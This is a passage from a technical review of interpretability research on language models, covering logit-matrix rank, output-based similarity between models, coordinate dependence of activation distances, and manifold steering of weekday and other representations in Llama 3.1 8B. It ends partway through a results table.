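To sample the matrix, Golowich and colleagues took 200-character passages from Wikipedia and cut each at a random point. They kept the beginnings of some passages as histories and the ends of others as futures, about 10,000 of each, and joined every history to every future. The full matrix would have about ten trillion entries, so for each future they kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow it without a history. They got similar results with 200 tokens and with 50 random tokens.

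Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 terms, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The singular values are the sizes of these terms, from largest to smallest. Keeping the *r* largest terms gives the best approximation of rank *r*, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values.

In the models that Golowich and colleagues tested, the singular values roughly follow a power law,

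σᵢ ≈ C · i^−α

where *i* is the position in the list. For OLMo-7B, the exponent α is about 0.536. Most of the other trained models also had exponents slightly above 0.5, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. For OLMo-1B before any training, it was about 0.374.

When the singular values fall as i^−α with α greater than 0.5, a fixed rank is enough for a given relative error, however large the matrix. This is because the squares of the singular values fall as i^−2α, and their sum stays finite as the matrix grows only if 2α is greater than 1. If α is less than 0.5, the required rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

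For each exponent, the table gives the share of the matrix's total squared size that a rank-500 approximation leaves out, assuming the power law holds exactly.

| Number of histories | Exponent 0.536 (trained) | Exponent 0.374 (untrained) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 40% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 61% | 100% |

The trained model is clearly closer to low rank, but at an exponent of 0.536, reducing the omitted share to 1% for an unlimited matrix would still take a rank of about 10²⁷. The true errors are probably smaller than those in the table, because Golowich and colleagues left the largest singular value out of the fit and the next few lie slightly above the fitted line. But they also note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as they add histories and futures. It is already close to the threshold, so the extrapolation to all possible texts is uncertain.

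Golowich and colleagues also measured the error as the average KL divergence between the original next-token distributions and those from the low-rank matrix. The error fell as a power law for ranks from 5 to 500, and this relationship hardly changed when they cut the number of entries by a factor of up to 16. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same three researchers measured the average absolute error per logit for OLMo2-1B. It fell in proportion to the rank raised to the power of about −0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. They prove that one can efficiently learn a model of low logit rank from its logits, but acknowledge that the proof requires the error to fall much faster.

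The sampling may also make a low rank more likely. Histories and futures come from different passages, so almost every combination joins two unrelated texts. The history may then affect the prediction in fewer ways than it would in a coherent document.

### Why the bottleneck does not explain the result

One might expect the extended matrix to inherit a low rank from the bottleneck. Golowich and colleagues show that it need not, and a small case is enough to see why. Suppose the bottleneck is so narrow that every list of logits is a multiple of one fixed list *v*. The entry for history *h*, future *f* and token *z* is then

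c(h, f) · v(z)

where c(h, f) can be any function of the combined text. Take three texts, use them as both histories and futures, and let c be 1 if the future repeats the history and 0 otherwise. The table of c is

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| History 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| History 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No row is a combination of the others, so the extended matrix has rank 3. With 10,000 texts it would have rank 10,000, even though the next-token logits still have rank 1. A low rank in the extended matrix therefore means that histories and futures interact in a limited number of ways.

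A good fit to a simple curve does not by itself show that a model learned this structure. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) fits a log-linear curve to the sorted logits of several language models and finds that the fit generally improves as it includes more of the list, but the same happens with random numbers. The untrained OLMo-1B is therefore an important control, because it has the same architecture and bottleneck as the trained model. Its singular values fall more slowly than the trained model's, and its approximation error does not follow a consistent power law as the matrix grows.

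Golowich and colleagues also followed OLMo-1B through training. The error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early on, then rose slowly towards its final value. This pattern would fit a model that learns broad regularities first and finer distinctions later, but the researchers do not determine the cause.

The rows also seem to reflect meaning. In Golowich and colleagues' Wikipedia sample, the row for a passage about a Nigerian airstrip is closest to the row for one about a Canadian air base, and the row for a passage about a German U-boat is closest to the row for one about a German floatplane. Linear relations among histories largely persist even when the futures are nonsense sequences of shuffled tokens, and different trained models share many of these relations. The relations are strong enough to generate coherent text for one prompt from a model's outputs on unrelated prompts.

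### Which texts different models treat as similar

One can also compare models by their outputs alone. Picozzi ranked pairs of texts by the Fisher–Rao distance between a model's output distributions for the two texts, then compared the rankings across models. The main test uses 200 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, which form 19,900 pairs. Because the method never directly compares one model's distribution with another's, the models can have different vocabularies. The ten models range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters and include recurrent and state-space networks as well as transformers.

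Picozzi reports mean rank correlations of 0.88 for outputs, 0.62 for mid-layer activations and 0.61 for last-layer activations. The last-layer result is the most informative because those activations determine the output distributions, and so contain all the information in them. The gap between 0.61 and 0.88 must therefore come from how the two distance measures weight that information. Picozzi compares activations by cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), which a few dominant directions can strongly affect.

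The ten models' outputs show high agreement on which texts are alike, even though the models often make different predictions for the same text. The agreement is unsurprising, since all ten learned to predict human text and perfect predictors of the same text would agree completely. However, these models are not close to that limit. Among pairs with the same tokenizer, the median distance between the square roots of their probabilities for the same text was 0.30 to 0.71, on a scale that ends at 1.41.

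Picozzi also tested simpler explanations for the agreement. Removing the effects of similar spelling, or of a predictor based on short word sequences, left at least 98% of it. To check whether the tokenizers were responsible, Picozzi converted each output into a distribution over the first byte of the following text. Models with different tokenizers still had an agreement of 0.91.

In a further experiment, Picozzi trained three kinds of network on eight pairs of artificial languages with known probabilities and the same token frequencies. Changing the language changed the distances between outputs by almost exactly the expected amount, while changing the architecture had little effect. This is good evidence that output geometry depends mainly on the training data, at least when the networks predict accurately. However, the preprint dates from September 2026, and no other group seems to have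 checked its results yet. Picozzi provides the code only on request.

### How activation distances can change while outputs stay the same

Picozzi's case for using outputs also rests on the objection that activation distances depend on the choice of coordinates. If the next step of a network multiplies an activation vector *h* by a matrix *W*, we can undo any invertible change *D* to the vector in the weights:

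h′ = Dh and W′ = WD⁻¹, so W′h′ = WD⁻¹Dh = Wh

To see how much the distances can change, suppose the four seasons lie on a circle of radius 1, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). If the first coordinate is tripled and the weights applied to it are divided by three, the circle becomes an ellipse.

| Pair | Distance on the circle | Distance on the ellipse |
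|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Summer and winter | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Spring and autumn | 2.00 | 6.00 |

Summer is closer to spring than to winter on the circle, but closer to winter on the ellipse. The ellipse is still a closed loop with the seasons in order.

The stretch also changes distances along the curve. On the circle, the point halfway between spring and summer is 0.79 from each. After the stretch, it is 1.19 from spring and 2.15 from summer. The objection therefore also applies to any comparison that uses distances along a fitted activation curve.

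Transforming a network's hidden activations can change the cosine similarity between them without changing the network's predictions. The size of the change depends on the transformation. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested this on two small image classifiers by applying an invertible matrix to the last hidden layer and adjusting the classifier's weights to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two vectors changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other.

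The transformation also changed which vectors were nearest neighbours. Cain compared each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after it by dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The average ratio was 0.72 in both networks. This corresponds to about 8.4 of the ten neighbours staying the same (8.4/11.6 ≈ 0.72), so about 16% changed, rather than the roughly 28% Cain infers.

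A milder transformation has less effect. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) rescaled each hidden unit of small networks by a factor between 0.5 and 2. A measure of how much the representation winds during training changed by 2.4% on average, and rotating the coordinates did not change it.

### What normalisation rules out

The objection is weaker for a transformer's residual stream, because the network normalises activation vectors before each layer uses them. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. If we triple the first coordinate, spring's vector becomes three times as long and summer's keeps its length. Normalisation then divides spring's vector by a larger number, so no fixed matrix can undo the stretch for both.

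Rotations don't cause this problem, because they leave every length unchanged. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) therefore considers only rotations and reflections for models with RMSNorm, and a smaller set of these for models with LayerNorm. Rotations and reflections preserve straight-line distances and cosine similarities, so they also preserve nearest neighbours and the variance of each principal component.

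Even so, some common measurements depend on the rotation. One way to decide how many principal components to keep is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the inputs and keep the components whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled ones. Karasan found that rotating the coordinates changed the number of components kept in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, even though the variances of the real components stayed the same.

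Normalisation does not fully answer the objection. A network with a modified normalisation step could use stretched coordinates and produce the same outputs, so the outputs alone cannot rule out such a network. Stretching is also possible in a standard transformer wherever one matrix directly follows another, as in the step that carries information through an attention head. The objection is correct about what outputs can determine, but researchers usually study networks with a particular architecture and training process, which may favour some coordinates.

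### How training can favour some coordinates

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study this question in networks with one hidden layer. The changes they consider that preserve a network's output can affect its hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. For example, a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero affects the distances between activations but not the output. In a simple logic task, they found networks that compute exactly the same function but whose hidden activations have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs.

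But they also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares leaves only one possible pattern. A single neuron that passes on positive inputs unchanged illustrates how this fixes the scale. Its effect on the output depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. Weights of 4 and 1 have the same product as 2 and 2, but their squares add up to 17 instead of 8, so minimizing the sum selects 2 and 2. If the product is 16, it selects 4 and 4, so a neuron that contributes more to the output also has larger activations.

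This makes activation distances more meaningful, because each feature counts in proportion to its effect. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes networks in this direction but does not guarantee the smallest possible weights. The proof also does not cover transformers.

Robustness to noise can have a similar effect. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyses two-layer linear networks, where the same function can also have very different internal representations. It finds that networks whose outputs are robust to small random errors in the weights have much less freedom in their representations, which must be specific to the task. The single-neuron example suggests why. An error in one weight changes the output by that error times the other weight, so the total effect of independent errors in both depends on the sum of the squared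 weights, which is again smallest for the balanced weights of 2 and 2.

These results make it plausible that the shapes in trained networks don't depend only on the choice of coordinates, and the partial agreement Picozzi found between the activations of different models also supports this. The results do not show that straight-line distance is the right measure. Cain suggests whitening as one explicit choice of coordinates. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which turns the circle and the ellipse of seasons into the same circle, apart from a possible rotation. But it also gives a direction with only slight noise as much weight as one that encodes the season.

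### Measuring an activation change by its effect on the output

Another option is to measure a small change in the activations by how much it changes the output distribution. Mathematicians call this pulling back a metric, in this case the Fisher metric behind the Fisher–Rao distance. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) gives the squared length of a small change in probabilities as

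Σ (change in pᵢ)² / pᵢ

so a change of a given size counts for more when the token is rare. To apply this to a change δ in the activations, we first calculate how the change moves the last activation vector, then how that movement affects the probabilities. The result is

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each activation on each entry of the last vector. H converts a small movement of the last vector into a squared Fisher length. *FishBack* (2026) derives this formula, and Picozzi uses the same one.

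Suppose a model has two possible tokens, one with probability *p*, and an activation change raises the difference between their logits by 0.2. The formula gives ½ × p(1 − p) × 0.2². For p = 0.5 this is 0.0050, which matches the exact KL divergence to two significant figures. For p = 0.99 it is only 0.0002. The same activation change therefore produces about 25 times as much KL divergence when the tokens are equally likely as when one has probability 0.99.

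The measure does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If we triple an activation coordinate, a step along it becomes three times as long, but each unit of length has a third of the effect on the output. Picozzi compared the formula's predictions with measured changes in output for 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

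For larger changes, J and H vary along the way, so one has to add up the lengths of many short steps, as with any distance along a curved surface.

The pulled-back metric also gives zero length to any change that does not affect the current output. In an RRXOR network, that could include the difference between two belief states with the same next-token distribution, even if the network uses that difference one token later. Measuring the effect on predictions after several possible futures, as the extended logit matrix does, would capture distinctions that matter later, but the distances would then depend on which futures the researcher chose.

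## Fitting both manifolds to the same task and comparing distances

The pulled-back metric measures an activation change by its effect on the output. Wurgaft and colleagues instead fitted one curve in activation space and another in output space, measured distances along each, and checked whether the two sets of distances were proportional. If they are, the two manifolds are isometric up to scale.

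The main experiments test Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of addition question. The weekday questions take the form "What day is four days after Monday?", with seven starting days and increments from one to seven. The month questions are similar. The letter questions add one or two to a letter, with answers from C to Z. The age questions give Alice's age, say that Bob is one to ten years older, and ask for Bob's age, with answers from 10 to 100.

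### A curve through the activations

The recipe for the activation manifold has five steps:

1. Run the model on every question and record the activation vector at the last token after layer 28.
2. Run PCA on these vectors and keep the first 64 components.
3. Average the vectors of all questions with the same correct answer, which gives one centroid per answer.
4. Give each centroid a coordinate along the curve. For letters and ages, this is its place in the sequence. For weekdays and months, it is the centroid's angle in the plane of the first two components.
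5. Pass a cubic spline through the centroids.

A cubic spline joins neighbouring centroids with cubic polynomials whose slopes and second derivatives match where they meet. For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues used a periodic spline, which joins the last centroid smoothly to the first. For letters and ages, they left the ends open. The curve passes exactly through every centroid, so it has no fitting error there, even if it describes the space between them badly.

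The second step matters mainly for the 909 age questions. The 49 weekday questions give 49 points, which vary in at most 48 dimensions around their average, so keeping 64 components discards nothing.

### A curve through the outputs

The outputs need extra steps, because a spline through probability distributions does not automatically consist of probability distributions:

1. For each question, add up the probabilities of all the spellings of each possible answer, such as "Monday" with and without a capital letter. Put the remaining probability in an "other" class. A weekday question then gives eight numbers.
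2. Average these distributions over all questions with the same correct answer.
3. Take the square root of each probability, which places each average on a sphere of radius 1.
4. Choose a base point *b* near the middle of these points and flatten the sphere around it, recording each point's direction and arc distance from *b*.
5. Fit the same kind of spline to the flattened points.
6. Wrap the spline back onto the sphere and square the coordinates to recover probabilities.

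The flattening is necessary because a straight line between the square roots of two distributions can pass through points that don't square to a valid distribution. For example, with two outcomes, the distributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are their own square roots, and the straight line between them has its midpoint at (0.5, 0.5). Squaring this gives (0.25, 0.25), which sums to only 0.5. The midpoint of the arc is (0.707, 0.707), and squaring it gives the valid distribution (0.5, 0.5).

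If *t* is the flattened vector of a point, its position on the sphere is

cos(|t|) · b + sin(|t|) · t/|t|

This always has length 1, so the squares always sum to one.

### Why the outputs form a loop

If Llama put all its probability on the correct day, the seven output distributions would not overlap and would all be equally far apart. The loop comes from the probability it gives to other answers. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that when the model answers Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday.

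Suppose a model assigns probability 0.8 to the correct day, 0.08 to each adjacent day, 0.015 to each day two away, and 0.005 to each day three away. The table gives the Hellinger distances between the distributions for different days, and compares them with the distances for a model that spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the six wrong days.

| Days apart | Leftover mostly on neighbours | Leftover spread evenly |
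|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

In the first case, the distance between points grows as the days get further apart, so the points form a loop in calendar order. In the second case, no order fits better than any other. Taking square roots gives small probabilities more weight (0.08 becomes 0.28), so a peaked distribution can still show a clear loop.

### How well the distances agree

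Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance between two centroids along each curve in 150 short steps, using straight-line steps for activations and Hellinger steps for outputs. They then correlated the two sets of distances. For comparison, they also correlated the straight-line distances between the same activation points with the distances along the output curve.

| Task | Questions | Centroids | Along both curves | Straight line in activation space |
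|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 84 | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 48 | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 909 | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The agreement along the curves is higher in every task, and Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two manifolds are approximately isometric.

The straight-line column is a weaker comparison than it looks, because it compares straight-line distances in one space with distances along a curve in the other. The direct Hellinger distance between the outputs for two ages also levels off once those outputs hardly overlap, while the distance along the curve keeps growing. A fairer comparison would use direct distances in both spaces, which Wurgaft and colleagues do not report. The low figure for ages may therefore mean only that both curves bend a lot.

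Seven days give only 21 pairs of centroids, which is few for a correlation, so Wurgaft and colleagues added four points along the curve between every pair of days. This gave them 91 points and, after they left out pairs on the same stretch, roughly 3,800 distances. But the added points come from the splines, not from Llama. Each curve depends on only seven centroids, so the 3,800 distances contain no more information about Llama than the centroids do.

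### How much the order contributes

Both curves visit the centroids in the same order, and this alone makes the distances agree to some extent. For example, the earlier model that spreads its leftover probability evenly has seven outputs that are all equally far apart. A spline through them in calendar order has seven equal steps, so days three apart are three times as far along the curve as neighbours. If the activations form an evenly spaced ring, the correlation would be nearly perfect, even though the distances between the outputs themselves don't depend on calendar order.

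Uneven steps have little effect on this when the sequence is long, because a long distance is the sum of many steps and their irregularities tend to cancel out. If step lengths in the two spaces are unrelated and typically differ from the average by 40%, a rough calculation still gives an expected correlation of about 0.99 for ages, 0.97 for letters, 0.9 for months and 0.86 for weekdays.

The reported score for months is no better than this. The scores for weekdays and letters are clearly better, so the steps must match more closely there, either because they are nearly even in both spaces or because they are uneven in the same way. Matching unevenness would be much stronger evidence of a shared geometry, but we cannot tell from the correlation which is true.

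The order is not always arbitrary. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied it. For weekdays and months, they assumed a closed loop but took each centroid's coordinate from its angle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, also checked the order of the weekdays. For every activation curve they fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven centroids followed the calendar, which is good evidence that the order is in the activations.

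Another way to avoid the problem is to measure distance along links between nearest neighbours, as Modell and colleagues did for calendar years. This method doesn't require knowing the order of the points in advance. The 91 ages would be dense enough to try it.

### Grids and cylinders learned in context

The four addition tasks use sequences that appeared many times in Llama's training data. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested structures that the model could learn only from its prompt. They assigned unrelated nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the sites of a 5×5 grid, then built the prompt by listing the nouns along a random walk between neighbouring sites. After 2,048 nouns, the model can predict which nouns may follow. On a second structure, a 9×9 cylinder, it put over 80% of its probability on valid neighbours.

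A position on a grid needs two coordinates, so the researchers fitted a surface with a thin plate spline. Just as a cubic spline gives a smooth curve through a set of points, a thin plate spline gives the surface through them with the least total bending,

∫ ‖∇²f‖²

where *f* maps grid coordinates to points in activation or output space, and ∇²f contains its second derivatives. The researchers supplied the coordinates of every site. For the cylinder, they also placed copies of each site one full turn before and after it, which makes the surface join up with itself.

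Distances along the activation surface and the output surface had a correlation of 0.99 for both the grid and the cylinder. When activation distances were measured in a straight line instead, the correlation was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. The activation surface for the grid looked like part of a sphere, which Wurgaft and colleagues attribute to the random walk visiting inner sites more often than outer ones.

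The "geodesic" distances here are also less exact than on a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues measured along the straight line between two sites in grid coordinates, which may not be the shortest path on a bent surface. They used the same line for both surfaces, which also favours agreement.

A more basic difficulty is that direct distances between ideal outputs do not reproduce the grid. A perfect predictor would divide its probability among the current site's neighbours. Adjacent sites on a grid have no neighbours in common, so their output distributions would not overlap, and their Hellinger distance would be 1. Two inner sites that touch diagonally share two of their four neighbours, so their distance would be only 0.71. The fitted surface does reproduce the grid, because it connects the sites according to the coordinates it was given.

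The cylinder's straight-line result is better evidence because it uses the distances between the 81 activation centroids without fitting a surface through them. The correlation of 0.81 suggests that Llama's activations are arranged much like the cylinder, even if the supplied coordinates determine most of the output surface's shape.

### Positions in a video model

The last test uses Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build momentum to climb out of a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and the driver's action. The network's first part, the encoder, compresses each frame to 64 numbers. A linear probe recovers the car's position from these numbers with an R² of about 0.95.

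The researchers recorded activations from 100 runs, averaged them within narrow ranges of position, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then compared distances between all 1,225 pairs of 50 positions. Distances along the output curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the activation curve, but only 0.06 with straight-line distances between activations.

But the "output" in this comparison is not the predicted frame. Wurgaft and colleagues computed a distribution over positions directly from the encoder's activation vector *v*:

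probability of position b ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5)

where μ_b is the point on the activation curve for position *b*. A position gets a high probability if its point on the curve is close to *v*. The rest of the network plays no part.

Much of the agreement follows from this formula. Suppose *v* moves 0.1 along a fairly straight stretch of the curve. Its distance to nearby points ahead falls by 0.1 and its distance to those behind rises by 0.1, so their exponents change by 0.2 in opposite directions. This is true anywhere on such a stretch, so equal steps along the activation curve produce roughly equal changes in the distribution. The correlation of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence about how the network's behaviour relates to its activations. Testing that relationship would require distances between predicted frames.

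The 0.06 reflects a property of the encoder, which gives similar vectors to the wall at one end of the track and the goal near the other. The activation curve therefore nearly closes on itself, so the two places are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Their computed distributions are also similar, by construction, so in this case measuring along the curves hides a closeness that exists in both spaces.

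### One layer, close to the output

All the language results come from layer 28 of a 32-layer model, at the position where it gives its answer. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished working out the answer. However, so few layers remain that we should expect similar activation vectors to produce similar outputs. The activation lengths, like all activation distances, also depend on the coordinates that training produced.

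Their appendices contain no distance comparison at other layers or in other language models. For the one additional model, Llama 3.1 70B, they plotted weekday centroids at layer 70 but did not report a correlation.

Gupta and colleagues studied earlier layers, using the same weekday questions and Llama 3.1 8B. At the answer position, the activations in layer 2 do not yet identify the correct day, and decoding accuracy stays at or below 80% until layer 18, so there is no early version of the answer ring to compare with the outputs. There is a ring for the starting day at that day's own token from layer 2. When the researchers moved activations around this ring at a constant speed, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. The same movement around the answer ring at layer 28 changed the output much more smoothly. Approximate isometry may therefore be a property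 of the last stage of the calculation, when the model turns its answer into probabilities.

### What averaging hides

Each weekday centroid is an average over seven questions, and each letter centroid is an average over only two. The correlations do not measure how far individual activation vectors lie from the curve.

Averaging by correct answer can also create part of the pattern. The closely related Llama 3 8B got many weekday questions wrong in the tests by Engels and colleagues. Suppose the correct answer to seven questions is Friday, and a model is certain of Friday on six of them and certain of Saturday on the other. The average distribution gives Friday 0.86 and Saturday 0.14, which looks like mild uncertainty between neighbouring days, although the model was never uncertain. The activation centroid also shifts towards Saturday. If mistakes tend to fall on neighbouring days, they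 would therefore help produce a loop in both spaces. Grouping the questions by the model's own answer, or plotting individual distributions, would show how much of the loop comes from errors.

In the 70B experiment, a single centroid averages away real structure. Wurgaft and colleagues split the questions into four groups by the size of the number added, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed its own circle, and the circles stacked into a curved cylinder. The model was less certain of its answers for larger additions, so position along the cylinder seems related to confidence.

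Gupta and colleagues measured the scatter in ordinary web text, using 32,799 short excerpts that end in a weekday. Activation vectors for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their centroid. Neighbouring centroids were only 0.90 apart, so the clusters overlap considerably in the plane of the ring.

Most of this scatter comes from the text before the weekday. The researchers replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven resulting vectors from each. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. The preceding text therefore mostly shifts the whole ring rather than moving a vector from one day towards the next. Centroids summarize the days' relative positions reasonably well, but few activations lie along the curve between them.

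To find out whether anything belongs in those gaps, Gupta and colleagues re-examined the shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen with phrases such as "very early on Monday". Clock times also caused such shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. This considerably weakens the case for a continuous ring.

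They also tested sentences that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the vector at the end of the sentence moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed in line with one of the days. For days two or three apart, the vectors formed two clusters, so averaging over both would put the centroid between the two days, where there are few vectors. For neighbouring days, the clusters were too close together to separate clearly.

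Weekdays are discrete, so gaps between them are less surprising than gaps in a representation of colour or length would be. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test a continuous concept.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, object that the spline method requires researchers to label every question and decide in advance whether the curve closes, and that only the centroids determine the curve's shape. They propose training a small network to convert activation vectors into vectors with fewer dimensions, so that the distances between the new vectors match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. Every recorded activation then influences the geometry, and the researcher no longer has to label the questions or choose an order, but still has to list the possible answer tokens.

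This method removes some of the assumptions but cannot replace the distance comparison. A network trained to reproduce output distances will show agreement between the two spaces by design, so it cannot provide independent evidence that they agree. The method also does not solve the shortage of data. Oozeer and colleagues used 1,029 weekday prompts, but these are 21 paraphrases of each of 49 questions. They describe their data as finite and clustered, and claim only that a smooth low-dimensional approximation is useful, not that a true activation manifold exists.

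## Testing the link by changing activations

The activation and output manifolds can match even if the network doesn't use their shape. Suppose the last layers of Llama detect each weekday by its own direction, and the arrangement of the days in a ring has no other effect on them. The average activations and average outputs could still both form loops in calendar order, because neighbouring days appear in similar contexts and are easy to confuse. To find out whether the shape matters, a researcher has to move an activation vector along the activation manifold and see how the model's output changes.

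Wurgaft and colleagues tested the link this way on the four addition tasks, using the curves they had already fitted. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on a question up to layer 28, replaced the activation vector at the last token with one they chose, and then ran the remaining layers. The output then depends on the new vector and on any information those layers take from earlier tokens.

### Two paths from Monday to Thursday

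For each pair of answers, the researchers took 50 points along a path between the two activation centroids, h₀ and h₁. In linear steering, the path is a straight line:

(1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁, with t going from 0 to 1

In manifold steering, they averaged positions on the fitted curve instead of averaging vectors:

s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two centroids on the curve, and s converts a position into an activation vector. The researchers made every replacement in the same 16 randomly chosen questions and averaged the outputs. They used all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays and 50 random pairs for each of the other tasks.

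Manifold steering from Monday to Thursday shifts the probability steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. Linear steering makes it jump between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some linear steering paths, tokens unrelated to the task together receive more probability than any single answer.

A small calculation shows how such a jump can happen. Assume that the last layers compute each day's logit as a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. Assume also that, at any day's centroid, each day's logit is ten times the similarity between the two days in the earlier weekday example (1 for the day itself, 0.6 for a neighbour, 0.2 at two days' distance and 0 at three). Along the straight path from Monday's centroid to Thursday's, Monday's logit falls from 10 to 0, Thursday's rises from 0 to 10, and Tuesday's falls from 6 to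 2. Tuesday's logit overtakes Monday's two-thirds of the way along, but Thursday's is already higher than both.

| Share of the way | Straight path | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Monday 0.96 | Monday 0.96 |
| One-third | Monday 0.77, Tuesday 0.10 | Tuesday 0.96 |
| Two-thirds | Thursday 0.77, Wednesday 0.10 | Wednesday 0.96 |
| End | Thursday 0.96 | Thursday 0.96 |

Halfway along the straight path, Monday and Thursday each have a probability of 0.33, and Tuesday and Wednesday each have 0.12. The curved path produces the days in between because it passes through their centroids.

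### Path energy

To score a whole path, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output was from the nearest point on the output manifold and added up the distances over the 50 points:

E = Σ over the points of [ min over q of −ln Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ) ]

Here p is the model's output at one point of the path, and q ranges over the distributions on the output manifold. The quantity in brackets is the Bhattacharyya distance from p to the manifold. For example, if p is split evenly between Monday and Thursday and the nearest point on the manifold puts all the probability on Monday, the overlap is √0.5 ≈ 0.707 and the distance is −ln 0.707 ≈ 0.35. A path with low energy is called natural because its outputs resemble those the model produces without intervention.

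| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The curve has lower energy in every task, with p-values below 0.001. Dividing the energy by 50 gives the average distance per point. For weekdays, this is about 0.007 on the curve and 0.019 on the line, or overlaps of 0.99 and 0.98. Most outputs on the straight weekday paths are therefore close to the manifold, and clearly unnatural ones must be rare. For ages, the overlaps are about 0.90 and 0.76, so even manifold steering produces outputs noticeably different from the model's usual ones.

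The plotted transitions may look smoother than they are. If the model switches abruptly on each of the 16 questions, but at slightly different points, the average still changes gradually. This doesn't affect the energies, because the researchers computed them for each question before averaging.

### Advantages built into the comparison

Some of the curve's advantage comes from passing through the activation centroid of every day on its route, rather than from its curvature. The straight line passes through no centroids between its ends. When manifold steering reaches Tuesday's centroid, the model should produce something close to Tuesday's average output, which lies on the output manifold by construction. The points between centroids are more informative, but Wurgaft and colleagues do not score them separately.

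A better comparison would be a chain of straight segments from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, which passes through the same days as the spline without following its curve. If the chain scored as well as the spline, the benefit would come from passing through the days in order and not from the shape of the curve between them. This comparison matters especially for weekdays, because Gupta and colleagues found few activations between one day and the next.

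The score also counts any output away from the fitted curve as unnatural, even if it suits the context. For example, a model could reasonably split its probability between Monday and Thursday after a sentence about a flight that leaves on either day.

The two methods also replace different parts of the vector. Linear steering replaces all 4,096 numbers, while manifold steering changes only the components along 64 PCA directions and keeps the rest from the original question. For weekdays and letters, this probably makes no difference, because there are so few questions that 64 directions cover all the variation among them, and the rest of the vector is the same for every question. For months and ages, which have more questions, this could account for part of the gap.

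Vector length may also account for some of the extra energy. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* reports that concepts in seven language models depend mainly on the angle of the activation vector, but that its length still affects how stable steering is. A straight path between two equally long vectors changes both angle and length. If the vectors are 60 degrees apart, the midpoint has 87% of their length, and if they are 120 degrees apart, it has half. Stretching each point on the path back to the original length would show how much of the extra energy comes from the change in length, but Wurgaft and colleagues don't report this control.

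### From the outputs back to the activations

If the two manifolds correspond, it should also be possible to recover the activation curve from the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output manifold between two answers and took 20 distributions along it as targets. They then searched for an activation path that would make the model produce those distributions.

The search began with the straight line between the two activation centroids. It adjusted ten control vectors, joined by a smooth spline, to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets. The search did not use the fitted activation curve between the centroids, so any bend towards that curve had to come from matching the outputs.

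The researchers scored the fit as

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the path to the curve) / (squared distances from the path to its own average)

with both quantities added up over the points of the path. A path on the curve scores 1. A straight line already does well against a gentle arc, scoring about 0.74 against a quarter of a circle but 0 against half a circle, so the scores need a straight path for comparison.

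| Task | R² of the optimised path | R² of the straight path |
|---|---|---|
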